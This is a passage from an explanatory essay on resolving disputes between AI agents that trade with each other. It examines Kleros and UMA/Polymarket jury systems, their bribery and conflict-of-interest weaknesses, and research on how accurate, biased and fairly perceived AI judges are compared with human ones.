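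Kleros's main defence is the appeal. If the jurors expect the buyer to appeal and win, a lone juror who refuses the bribe will collect $35, while a juror who took it ends up with $5.50. The seller would have to pledge more than $45 per juror to make taking the bribe more profitable, which is more than the file is worth. The seller would also have to corrupt a majority of each appeal panel, which is four of the seven jurors on the first appeal, eight of 15 on the second and 16 of 31 on the third.

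This works only if someone pays for the appeal. The buyer would have to put up $35 to defend a $40 claim, and another $75 if the case went further. Kleros lets outsiders fund an appeal in return for a share of what the other side stakes, so a buyer with a strong case doesn't need much money. Lesaege and colleagues acknowledge that some cases will not be clear enough for anyone to fund. Again, the defence is much weaker for the 600 near-duplicates than for the file that never arrived.

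Buterin thought such schemes could be partly fixed, mainly with large deposits, and might work in practice without being sound in theory. He pointed out that bitcoin mining has the same weakness and has survived.

### What Kleros has decided

*Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) reports that Kleros had handled more than 1,500 disputes since 2019 and calls it the most active service of its kind on Ethereum. Aragon's similar court had decided fewer than 50. Alibaba's juries handled several thousand a day. A second version of Kleros had reached 100 cases in its public test by September 2025 (Kleros, 2025), and Kleros was still simplifying its contracts in May 2026 (Kleros, 2026).

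The cases include escrow and insurance disputes, but many are about lists, such as whether a token's entry in a register meets the register's written rules. Jurors can check the entry against those rules, much as they could check work against an acceptance test. A good record on lists would therefore be weak evidence of how well jurors handle complaints about quality, and there is no public breakdown of results by type of case.

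The figures for jurors' pay are rough. *Kleros DAO Analysis*, a post on the blogging site Steemit, counts just over 900 disputes, well below the other total, and more than 350 ether in fees, or about 0.4 ether per dispute, shared among all the jurors on all the panels. Jurors also earn tokens for keeping their stake in place, and Kleros' *KIP-66* records that they received 61.7 million PNK this way between January 2024 and October 2025. According to the Steemit post, jurors have won or lost only about 2 million PNK through their votes since 2018. If both numbers are right, jurors have earned far more tokens for keeping their stake in place than for agreeing with the final ruling.

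*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) found no study of how often Kleros's jurors decide wrongly, and called it a conjecture that the focal point is the truth. As with Taobao's juries, there is no independent right answer to compare the verdicts with. Critics have instead argued from group behavior, saying that people put in less effort when they work collectively and that a crowd may settle on whatever its least sophisticated members would think. In Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, the court's supporters respond to the point about effort by saying that lazy voting loses money on average. Under the formula of Kleros's own designers, whether it does depends on the deposit and on how clear the question is.

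A more serious complaint is that jurors may gain from their own rulings. In *The Kleros experiment has failed*, an insurance claimant writing as deepfivalue alleges that linked accounts with money in an insurance fund cast more than half the votes in several rounds on claims against that fund. The author took part in one of the cases and admits to being biased, and the allegation relies on the author's own tracing of the accounts. One of the disputed claims eventually succeeded. But the rules do make this possible, because the draw depends only on how many tokens an account has staked, not on whether its owner gains from the ruling. The risk is greatest in a small court, where a majority of the tokens costs less, though an appeal can move the case to a court with more jurors.

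### A lease in Guadalajara

Kleros can enforce its own rulings when an escrow holds the money. It could not do so in one Mexican case, because the dispute was over a building lease. The landlord and tenant had agreed in September 2020 that an arbitrator would run the proceedings and Kleros would decide the substance. The arbitrator referred the case to Kleros on 3 November, and its three jurors ruled for the landlord on 23 November. Four days later, the arbitrator signed an award adopting their decision. A Mexican court ordered the award's enforcement on 28 May 2021. These dates come from Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox*.

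Virues, a Mexican lawyer and graduate of a Kleros fellowship, presents this in *How to Enforce Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?* as proof that a court can enforce a blockchain ruling under existing law. The proof is limited because the court enforced an award signed by a human arbitrator, and the operative part of the award did not mention Kleros. A reader, Abeer Sharma, commented under the Wolters Kluwer article that the tenant seemed not to have contested enforcement, so the court never had to decide whether it was acceptable for three anonymous jurors to settle the case.

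The arrangement is still a useful model for disputes between agents when the escrow is already empty, because a named arbitrator turns the jurors' decision into a ruling that a court will recognise. But the arbitrator's fee would make it too expensive for a dispute over a $40 file, and three weeks is a long time to wait for a ruling on one.

### How Polymarket settles a bet

UMA has handled far more money than Kleros, mostly through Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events by buying contracts that pay a dollar if the event happens. Polymarket uses optimistic settlement, which means a proposed result stands unless someone challenges it. Both the proposer and the challenger must post a bond. The first challenge leads to a new proposal. If someone challenges that too, the question goes to UMA's token holders, who have about two days to vote.

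UMA lets any token holder vote instead of drawing a jury, and each vote counts in proportion to the holder's tokens. In *Strange Judges*, readon describes mostly anonymous voters trading arguments and links on the chat service Discord before they vote. Voters in the minority pay a penalty, so they have the same incentive as Kleros jurors to guess what others will say, but UMA has no larger panel to appeal to. *Accord* (2026), a paper on a rival jury system, recounts how one holder with about 25% of the voting power changed the result of a $7 million market in March 2025.

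According to Webull, Polymarket told the Wall Street Journal that 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote by UMA token holders. If so, the other 99.8% settle in the cheap first stage because nobody challenges the proposed result twice, which is encouraging for any escrow that uses optimistic settlement. Still, Market Briefs reports that 230 contracts went to a ruling in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, and that the past year's disputes covered nearly 2,000 contracts with roughly $5 billion at stake.

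### Did Strategy sell by 31 May?

Polymarket users could bet on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company known for buying and holding bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, the company disclosed in a securities filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May, at an average of $77,135 each. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026), somebody then proposed "No" as the outcome and somebody else challenged it. After a second "No" proposal was also challenged, the market, which had more than $60 million in trading, went to the token holders.

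Nobody disputed that the sale took place before the deadline and that the public learned of it afterwards. Those who had bet on "Yes" argued that the question was about the date of the sale. Polymarket told voters in a notice that no filing, blockchain data or credible report had confirmed a sale within the period, and that later confirmation did not count. Similar contracts with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December had already paid out as "Yes".

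Polymarket cannot overrule UMA's voters, but a public statement from the platform may be enough to decide the outcome, because voters lose money for being in the minority and the statement gives them an obvious answer to agree on. Before the vote, "No" was trading at 89 cents and "Yes" at 12. One trader had bet $19,610 on "Yes" and stood to receive about $200,000 if the voters read the rule in favor of "Yes".

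Two weeks later, traders in a much larger market could not agree on whether an interim agreement satisfied a contract that required a "permanent" peace deal with Iran (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). As with the "deduplicated" records, no amount of evidence about the agreement can settle what the people who wrote the contract meant by "permanent".

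An agent that commissions work could easily make either mistake. "Delivered by Friday" might mean that the seller finishes uploading the file by Friday, or that the buyer can confirm by then that it has arrived. The agent should specify which in the brief. Paying more voters, or more honest ones, would not have supplied the missing definition in either Polymarket case, and could at most have made it more likely that someone without a bet chose the meaning.

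### Judges with money on the result

In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal compared voting records on the blockchain with Polymarket accounts to see how many of UMA's voters had bets of their own. Chepkova (2026) summarises the findings in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result, and readon reports more than 300 such disputes.

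A voter with a Polymarket account may have no bet on the question at hand, so the 60% does not measure bias. The one-in-five figure is more troubling, though it includes cases where the voter with the bet held too few tokens to affect the result. It is also probably too low, because the Journal could count only the wallets it managed to connect. Concentrated token ownership makes both problems worse, since a bet by one of the ten largest holders can matter a great deal. CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* cites a separate Bloomberg analysis in which nine wallets controlled half the votes.

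None of this proves voters changed results to win their bets. An earlier analysis by DL News found that prominent members of one trading group had won thousands of dollars in disputed markets and had rarely lost. They may have swayed the disputes or may just be good at reading the rules. One member denied wrongdoing and said members often disagreed about results.

The penalty for voting with the minority won't reliably keep voters honest when they have a stake in the outcome. It might cost a voter a few hundred dollars, while a bet like the one on Strategy could bring in $180,000. A large holder may also avoid the penalty by helping to create the majority. Kleros's deposits and the formula for an evaluator's bond have the same limitation, because each deters dishonesty only up to the size of the deposit, and an outside interest can be larger.

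UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on contracts while holding a position in them, and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Traders do know the rules of these markets, and people with nothing at stake have little reason to study them. But Taobao found jurors who knew its marketplace well and had no money in the case before them. UMA could similarly let traders vote on every question except those they had bet on. This would be hard to enforce, because traders are anonymous and can bet from one wallet and vote from another.

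A single $40 sale would attract few such voters, because only the buyer and seller would gain from the result. A company that sells thousands of data files a day would have more reason to care how a panel interprets "deduplicated", and if panel members buy their seats with tokens, the company can buy seats too.

### What UMA and Polymarket changed

Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) had already described a growing backlash from users against anonymous voters the previous August. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, had told DL News that the company took extra care in scrutinising prediction markets. After the Journal's report, Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" and indicated that improvements were coming. According to CryptoRank, Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, has since paused reforms it had promised. In July,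 Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation. The basic procedure remains in use. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* describes a market that reached the final stage in early December 2026, again after two challenges.

Chepkova explains that outsourcing dispute decisions from 2022 helped Polymarket argue that it was a decentralised offshore system outside the reach of the US derivatives regulator. Its rival Kalshi, which that regulator supervises, decides disputes itself under rules it has filed, so users know who decided and whom to complain to. Another competitor, Hyperliquid, doesn't hold a vote. The computers that run its blockchain check each contract against a news or data source named in advance.

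Hyperliquid's method would suit disputes about a price or a delivery time. It would have prevented the argument over Strategy only if the contract had also said whether the date of the sale or the date of the news counted. Kalshi's method can handle a vague contract because someone is responsible for interpreting it. For agents, the nearest equivalent is a marketplace whose own staff rule on disputes, as eBay's did. Such staff may favour the sellers who bring in the most business, but the marketplace knows who its staff are and can keep them off cases in which they have an interest.

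### Are the jurors still people?

Like BNB Chain's voting contract, Kleros and UMA can't distinguish a person's vote from a program's. Lesaege and colleagues plan courts that admit only jurors listed on Proof of Humanity, a register of distinct people. That would stop one person from posing as twenty, but it wouldn't show that the person had read the evidence. A court's policy can require jurors to explain their votes, but as the designers acknowledge, a smart contract can't distinguish a sensible explanation from random characters. They propose a special court to punish jurors who break the rules. That court would have trouble with explanations written by a language model, because they would usually look more careful than a tired juror's.

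Kleros itself is experimenting with combining AI and human jurors. Its September 2025 update describes Mirrorfall, a prototype for disputes over whether one image copies another's likeness. Several AI models give a first opinion, and human jurors can then give theirs. The parties know which part of a Mirrorfall answer comes from AI, but they get no notice when a juror privately pastes evidence into a chatbot. The blockchain cannot show how many jurors already do this.

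The incentives favour relying on a model. In the earlier example, a careful juror spent $2 worth of time on the file and earned $2.88 after that cost. If a model can predict the winning side equally well for two cents, the same juror earns $4.86. The model only has to give the answer that the other jurors will give, even if that answer is wrong, and it does that best when they all ask the same model. Its mistakes then become the majority view, and jurors who read the file themselves and disagree lose their deposits. An appeal would help only if the seven new jurors worked differently from the first three. Otherwise, the buyer and seller of the supplier records will have spent $50 in fees on one model's opinion, which either of their agents could have asked for before the dispute began.

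## Do AI judges rule as well as people, and are their rulings accepted?

A juror who pastes the evidence into a chatbot secretly lets a model decide the case. A marketplace could openly have a language model rule on the 600 near-duplicates within seconds. Before agreeing to that, the buyer and seller would want to know how often the model rules correctly, and each would have to be willing to accept an unfavorable ruling. Nearly all the evidence on accuracy and acceptance comes from court cases and consumer disputes between people.

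### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran of the University of Chicago Law School gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal by the defendant in an international war crimes case. In an earlier experiment, 31 US federal judges had decided the same appeal. It had four versions, which varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Legally, only the precedents should have mattered.

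The human judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like the professional judges, but none worked.

With 31 judges and four versions, only about eight saw each file, so the size of the human effect is uncertain. The experiment also had no agreed right answer, so it shows what influences each kind of judge but not how often each is correct.

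Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), comes closer to measuring accuracy. In its test case, a driver gives a friend a lift, has an accident and injures the friend, and the judge must decide which place's law applies. According to Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the versions varied in how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. Under a rule, the judge might always have to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A standard leaves the judge more room, and might call for the law of the place with the closest connection to the case.

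GPT-5 applied the law correctly every time, but the 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did not. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, though the difference could be due to chance, and they made mistakes even under the rule. Posner described these results in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, and said that the judges had sometimes got the facts wrong as well as the law.

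That is a strong result on a technical question. A judge who has to decide which law governs an accident can look up the test and apply it to the facts in the file. Many questions about a marketplace's rules are like this, such as whether an objection arrived within the permitted three days or which version of the seller's terms applied. The dispute over the supplier records can't be settled this way, because no rule defines "deduplicated".

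### When is strictness a fault?

Posner does not conclude that GPT-5 would make a better judge. In the lecture he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" According to a Washington Post column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the first experiment reveals either the "manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom", and possibly both.

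The case for fallibility is that how likeable a defendant seems has no bearing on whether the lower court got the law right. An unlikeable defendant has good reason to prefer a judge who ignores likeability. The case for wisdom is that written rules never cover everything. Suppose a marketplace gives buyers three days to object, and a buyer's agent objects two minutes late because the marketplace's own server was down. A judge who sticks to the text would rule for the seller. Most people would want an exception, but whoever wrote the rules hadn't thought of one. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* makes the related point that what people call fairness in a judge includes several things that can conflict, and getting the law and the facts right is only the first.

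In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran want AI to support human judges instead of imitating them completely. Posner also urged caution in the lecture because language models learn law from published opinions, which give what he calls the official story of why judges decide as they do and often leave out their real motives. A model can therefore write a convincing opinion without having learned what moved the judges.

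This objection is weaker for trade between agents than for a criminal court. An agent can read the entire rulebook before every deal and adjust its price accordingly, but only if the judge will apply the rules as written. Judges also have less reason to feel sympathy, since they may not know who the principals are. The buyer whose objection came two minutes late does need a judge who can make exceptions. But a marketplace could give an AI judge that power by writing a general exception for faults in its own systems, and the dispute would then be about whether the exception applies.

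### Asking a model what a word means

Some judges have already used language models for a question similar to the one about "deduplicated". In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, an American appeal over an insurance policy, Judge Kevin Newsom consulted an AI model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". He found the answer helpful and disclosed his use of the model, though the case was decided on other grounds.

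Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that language models can make legal interpretation objective. The reasoning behind that claim is that a model trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing has, in effect, surveyed how people use a word, so its answer might be more objective than a judge's own sense of the language.

An experiment by the law professor Jonathan Choi gives a practical reason to side with them. Choi put five legal questions to ChatGPT, each in 2,000 different wordings, and the answers changed with the wording. In the case of the supplier records, an AI judge asked "Does a deduplicated file contain near-duplicates?" might pick a different winner than one asked "Is a file with no identical rows deduplicated?" Whoever phrases the question therefore has some control over the ruling, and each agent in a dispute will phrase it to suit itself.

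Choi's result seems to conflict with GPT-5's perfect consistency in the car accident case. The difference may be partly because GPT-5 is a newer model, but the tasks also differ. The accident file contained a legal test and the facts to apply it to, which constrained the answer however the question was put. A bare question about a word's meaning constrains the answer much less.

### Exams and prison sentences

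A Polish experiment found much lower accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. On the written rulings, they got 72% of the facts right on average and under 40% of the legal reasoning.

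The same models did very well at the mechanical part. GPT-4.1 identified dates, parties and procedural steps with over 97% accuracy. This fairly closely matches the division between checkable disputes and judgment disputes, and suggests an AI judge could be excellent at the first and poor at the second. The examiners also noticed that GPT-4.1's rulings looked professional enough to convince a non-expert, so a principal reading one could not easily tell that the reasoning was bad.

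All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI alone has released several generations since GPT-4.1, so the 40% is not a reliable estimate for a current model. The gap between 97% and 40% on the same exam is more likely to last, because finding a date will always be easier than weighing an argument.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy. It compared criminal sentences proposed by models with those of human judges in the same cases. Because nobody knows the correct sentence, it measured accuracy by closeness to the average of the judges' sentences. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The researchers inferred that a properly prompted model can sentence more accurately than a person.

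The inference holds only if the average is roughly right. Suppose three judges give two, four and six years, for an average of four, and a model gives three. The model is one year from the average and the judges are 1.33 years from it on average, so the model did better than a typical judge if the right sentence was four years. If it was six, the model was off by three years and the judges by only two on average. A model that stays near the middle repeats any mistake that most judges share.

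The study does establish that the models varied less from the norm than individual judges did. This consistency is valuable in its own right, because two sellers who deliver the same file should get the same ruling, and a marketplace that relies on many human judges will struggle to provide that.

### Order, length and a model's own prose

Models have their own biases. Much of what is known about them comes from tests in which a model picks the better of two answers, which is similar to choosing between two parties' submissions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of similar answers twice, swapping the order the second time. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times for only 65% of the pairs, and for another 30% it picked whichever answer came first.

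Length can mislead a model too. Two weaker models in the same tests usually preferred a longer answer that merely repeated itself, though GPT-4 seldom did. On ordinary pairs of answers, GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The models date from 2023, and the pairs in the order test were deliberately closely matched, so a current model should rule more consistently on a clear case.

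The order effect is also easy to detect. A marketplace can have the model decide every case twice, once with the buyer's submission first and once with the seller's. If the verdict changes, the case was too close for that model to judge. The second run costs a few cents. The same check doesn't work on a human judge, who can't forget the first hearing.

An AI judge's preference for its own kind of writing is harder to remove. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models tend to rate their own text above text that people consider equally good, and that models better at recognising their own writing showed a stronger preference. Those models are old, and current ones may have less of this preference. It can do harm because machines' work isn't always as good as people's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong of the research group Epoch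 AI tested six recent models on real tasks from the group's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

An AI judge's preference for machine writing would matter most in disputes over quality. Suppose a buyer complains that a machine-written market report is shallow, and the seller replies that it is as good as such reports get. A judge that rates machine-written reports too highly will tend to side with the seller. If the buyer submits a better report by a human analyst for comparison, the judge may not recognise that it is better. This bias doesn't depend on which side argued more skilfully, so giving both sides an equal hearing won't correct it.

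A party with a weak case may also be able to sway an AI judge by the way it presents that case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines this risk with questions about how American, English and Irish courts should rule.

### Why three AI judges may be no better than one

Courts often appoint three judges to guard against one judge's mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which lowers the error rate from 20% to 10.4%.

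Three copies of the same model that make the same mistakes are right 80% of the time, because the second and third votes only repeat the first. Real panels fall between this case and full independence. The middle column below assumes that in half of all cases the same influences lead all the judges to the same vote, and that in the other half they decide independently.

| Number of judges, each right 80% of the time | Unrelated mistakes | Shared in half of cases | Identical mistakes |
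|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% | 80% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 90% | 80% |

In the middle column, even a thousand judges could not do better than 90%. Adding votes to an AI panel costs almost nothing, but votes beyond the first few improve the result very little.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but the more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Choosing the three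 best models may therefore not provide three independent opinions.

The 60% figure comes from multiple-choice questions, so it can't be used directly in the table. A dispute with two possible outcomes has only one wrong answer, so the relevant figure is how often the models are wrong on the same cases. A marketplace could measure this by giving its AI judges a few hundred old disputes that careful people had already decided.

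Voting can even make rulings less accurate. Suppose a common misreading leaves each judge right only 40% of the time on some kind of question. A panel of three whose mistakes are otherwise unrelated would then be right 35.2% of the time. A panel helps only where its members are usually right, and the members of an AI panel may all be prone to misreading the same vague words.

Even a less accurate person can add more to a panel of AI judges than another copy of the same model. If two different models are each right 80% of the time, a human judge is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 88% of the time. On a panel with two copies of one model, the person's vote makes no difference, because the copies vote the same way and form a majority.

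Different models are still useful for finding hard cases. If two of them disagree about the supplier records, the marketplace knows the dispute deserves a closer look, but it learns much less when they agree.

### When the judge and a party run on the same model

A few companies supply most of the strongest models, so an AI judge will often run on the same model as one of the agents in the dispute. If the judge and the seller's agent both use Claude and the buyer's agent uses GPT, the judge may rate the seller's submission as clearer and better argued only because it resembles the judge's own writing.

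The judge may also share the seller's understanding of the deal. If the seller's agent took "deduplicated" to mean that no two rows are identical, a judge that is a copy of the same model may well read the word the same way, even if it has no stake in the result and nobody has bribed it. Human courts deal with a similar problem by disqualifying judges who are related to a party. A seller's relative could still read the contract differently from the seller, though, which a copy of the same model may not be able to do.

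If both agents and the AI judge run on the same model, neither side gains an advantage from its style. But the judge still decides the case by the reading all three share, which may not be what either principal meant. Under ERC-8183, the buyer chooses the evaluator, so a buyer could also deliberately pick one that runs on the same model as its own agent.

To guard against bias, the judge could be built on a different model from those the agents use, but every agent would have to declare its model, and the declaration would be hard to verify. It would also be out of date if a firm switched models between the deal and the dispute. If the two agents used the two leading models, the judge would have to come from a third company and might be weaker. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models acting as judges favour other models whose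 mistakes resemble their own, so choosing a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee neutrality.

### Do people accept a machine's ruling?

The loser can be convinced that the process was unfair even when the ruling is correct. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested how people judge the fairness of a process. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one short story about a man called John Smith, who loses in every version. In one, he seeks a refund in arbitration for a $2,500 camera after finding what he thinks is a smudge on the lens. In the others, he asks for bail or awaits his sentence for manslaughter.

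The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, whether John got a hearing, and whether the reasoning followed a flowchart that anyone could retrace. They described both the person and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

Participants rated the algorithm an average of 0.47 points lower than the person. A hearing and reasoning that people could follow each raised the rating by about 0.3 points. The camera dispute is the closest of the three cases to the supplier records, and the algorithm scored about 0.35 points below the human arbitrator in it. The setting made more difference than whether the judge was a person or an algorithm. Participants gave the human arbitrator in the camera case an average of 3.59, a full point less than they gave a human judge who refused bail. They may distrust arbitration that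 a shop has written into its terms, or they may have thought John was right about the smudge.

A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. They rated the human judge 0.58 points fairer than the AI judge. A hearing raised perceived fairness by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning by 0.30, about equally for both judges. Together these gains roughly equal the gap, so people saw an AI judge that offered both as about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting.

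Comparing an AI judge that offers a hearing with a human judge who doesn't is unfair to the human in a courtroom, where human judges can hold hearings too. The comparison is more realistic for a $40 case. No arbitrator will listen to both sides at length for that money, and may well only skim the file, but an AI judge can read everything the two agents have to say and answer each point.

The benefit of understandable reasoning may not extend so easily to language models. In the stories, anyone could retrace the flowchart and see what would have happened if one fact had been different. A language model gives its reasons in fluent prose, but as Posner noted, those reasons may not be what produced the decision. An AI judge that counted the near-duplicates and compared the total with a published threshold would be much closer to what the participants rated.

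People in Chen and colleagues' study seemed to prefer the human mainly because they expected a person to be more accurate and to consider the case more thoroughly. Whether the judge understood John's point of view, or gave him a chance to speak, explained less of the gap. This analysis was exploratory, and participants answered before ChatGPT existed, when few of them had talked with a capable AI. If the finding holds up, people could come to accept an AI judge with a good published record of accuracy, even if it didn't seem warm or human. But for judgment disputes, nobody yet has a set of right answers to measure accuracy against.

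### A person who barely looks

Later experiments added a third option, in which a human judge decides after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. People still rated the algorithm on its own as less fair than a human, but the gap disappeared when a human made the final decision.

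*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), the University of Hong Kong's account of the same research, reports that even a brief human review closed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges. Some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), Demir, Rose and colleagues found the same overall pattern with 264 participants, who rated decisions by an AI judge as significantly less fair than those by a human, and decisions by a human and an AI together as about equally fair.

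This result is worrying because it means a company can make its process seem fair just by having an employee click "approve" on each of the model's rulings. Chen and Hermstrüwer's team call this human-washing. People's sense of fairness is evidently a poor guide to whether the reviewer did anything. Whether a diligent reviewer could catch the model's mistakes is a separate problem.

All these participants judged a stranger's case from a few paragraphs, with no money at stake. None of them had to decide whether to obey, appeal or leave the marketplace. Someone who has just lost 40 dollars might look more closely at how long the reviewer spent on the case.

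### What arbitrators think

The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports on a survey, run with the legal research company Jus Mundi, in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who didn't. A single survey can't show whether experience creates trust, as the title suggests, or whether people who already trust AI are the ones who use it. The association also offers its own AI arbitrator, so it would welcome evidence of growing trust.

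In Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, the most common first reaction among arbitrators to using AI in their own work was complete rejection, at 28%. Another 17% cited unfamiliarity or discomfort with the tools, 15% cited ethical concerns or lack of trust, and 11% saw no point because they would soon retire. In a separate straw poll of 15 arbitrators in Southern California, 12 didn't use AI in their work. Arbitrators who fear losing fees also have a financial reason to be sceptical, though this presumably doesn't apply to those about to retire.

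The people who would choose an AI arbitrator seem more curious than hostile. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found that lawyers were excited about the American Arbitration Association's product, but that many didn't want to be the first to try it. The product started with construction disputes decided on documents alone, and a human arbitrator stays involved at every key stage. The law firm Quinn Emanuel quotes the association as saying that "no one is going to trust" an arbitrator that returns an answer two seconds after someone presses a button. That may be true of a builder and a client with a year's work in dispute, but two agents arguing over a data file might want a ruling even faster.

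### Whose trust counts when the parties are agents?

Researchers study perceived fairness largely because people are more willing to obey a decision they consider fair. An agent has no feelings about fairness, and with the money in escrow, it can be paid out without the loser's cooperation. On this view, the 0.47-point gap in perceived fairness that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found hardly matters for agents.

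Principals can act on their distrust of an AI judge. Before a deal, a company can tell its agent to avoid any marketplace where only a model decides disputes. Afterwards, it can sue the other principal, if it can find them, or dispute a card payment with its bank. A seller who expects unfair rulings will raise prices. These responses all depend on what the principal believes about the judge, and the principal may know only how many disputes its agent has lost.

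Principals will therefore probably judge the system by its totals more than by any one hearing. Someone who reads about a lost case in a list weeks later can't have felt unheard during it, but would easily notice if the company won 30% of its disputes as a buyer and 70% as a seller, and might want an explanation. The experiments with John Smith don't show how people react to such patterns, because each participant saw only one case, but this would be simple to test.

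Agents may come to choose judges themselves, comparing cost, speed and past rulings. An agent serving its principal well will prefer the judge most likely to rule for its side, as trademark owners may do when they choose who hears a domain name case. A judge's popularity with agents would then be weak evidence of fairness, unless buyers' agents and sellers' agents both chose the same judge.

Other people also have to accept the result. A regulator or a court may one day ask how the marketplace decided ten thousand disputes, and a lack of complaints from the agents won't satisfy either of them.

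### The faults of human judges

Human judges aren't a safe default either. The federal judges in the accident case ruled inconsistently on a question that the law answered, and those in the war crimes case let sympathy affect an appeal. On Taobao, jurors who were sellers voted for the seller slightly more often than jurors who were buyers did in the same cases. A marketplace that hires human judges for small disputes will get people with less training and much less time than federal judges.

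Human judges might also be biased against AI parties. Suppose a small firm's owner compiled the supplier records by hand, and the buyer used an agent. A judge who dislikes the spread of AI might resolve every doubt in the owner's favor, or feel that anyone who lets software spend money unsupervised deserves any loss that follows. None of the experiments on judges described here had an AI agent as a party, so the size of any such bias is unknown. Researchers could measure it by showing human judges the same file and changing only whether a person or an agent had delivered it.

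When both sides are agents, a general dislike of AI favours neither. In a dispute between a person and an agent, a human judge might favour the person, while an AI judge might favour whichever side's work or argument reads most like its own, which may be the agent's. The choice of judge could therefore decide a close case.

Human judges' errors are also more likely to cancel out over many disputes than an AI judge's. If human judges get one case in five wrong, and err as often for buyers as for sellers, a company with a thousand disputes will wrongly win about as many as it wrongly loses. An AI judge that misreads "deduplicated" will misread it every time, so every buyer who used the word loses, and sellers soon learn that they can safely deliver near-duplicates. But a consistent mistake is also easier to find. The marketplace can correct the model's instructions once and rerun the old cases,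 while a human judge's inconsistent rulings have no single error to fix.

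## Can people judge work they cannot fully check?

A human judge can improve on an AI's ruling only if the judge can tell good work from bad. Agents make this harder because they produce more material than anyone can read, work in fields the judge may not know, and argue persuasively for whichever side they represent. These obstacles are separate, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

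The supplier records are hard to check mainly because there are so many. At three seconds a row, a person would need more than eight hours to read all 10,000, and comparing every row with every other would mean checking about 50 million pairs. The judge can check a random sample instead. Suppose the buyer's software flags 600 rows as near-duplicates, and the judge draws 50 of them at random and compares each with its supposed match. If 45 really are the same company as their match, the number of real duplicates among the 600 is very probably between 470 and 575, and the check has taken less than an hour. The judge has to draw the sample, because the buyer would pick the 50 most obvious pairs.

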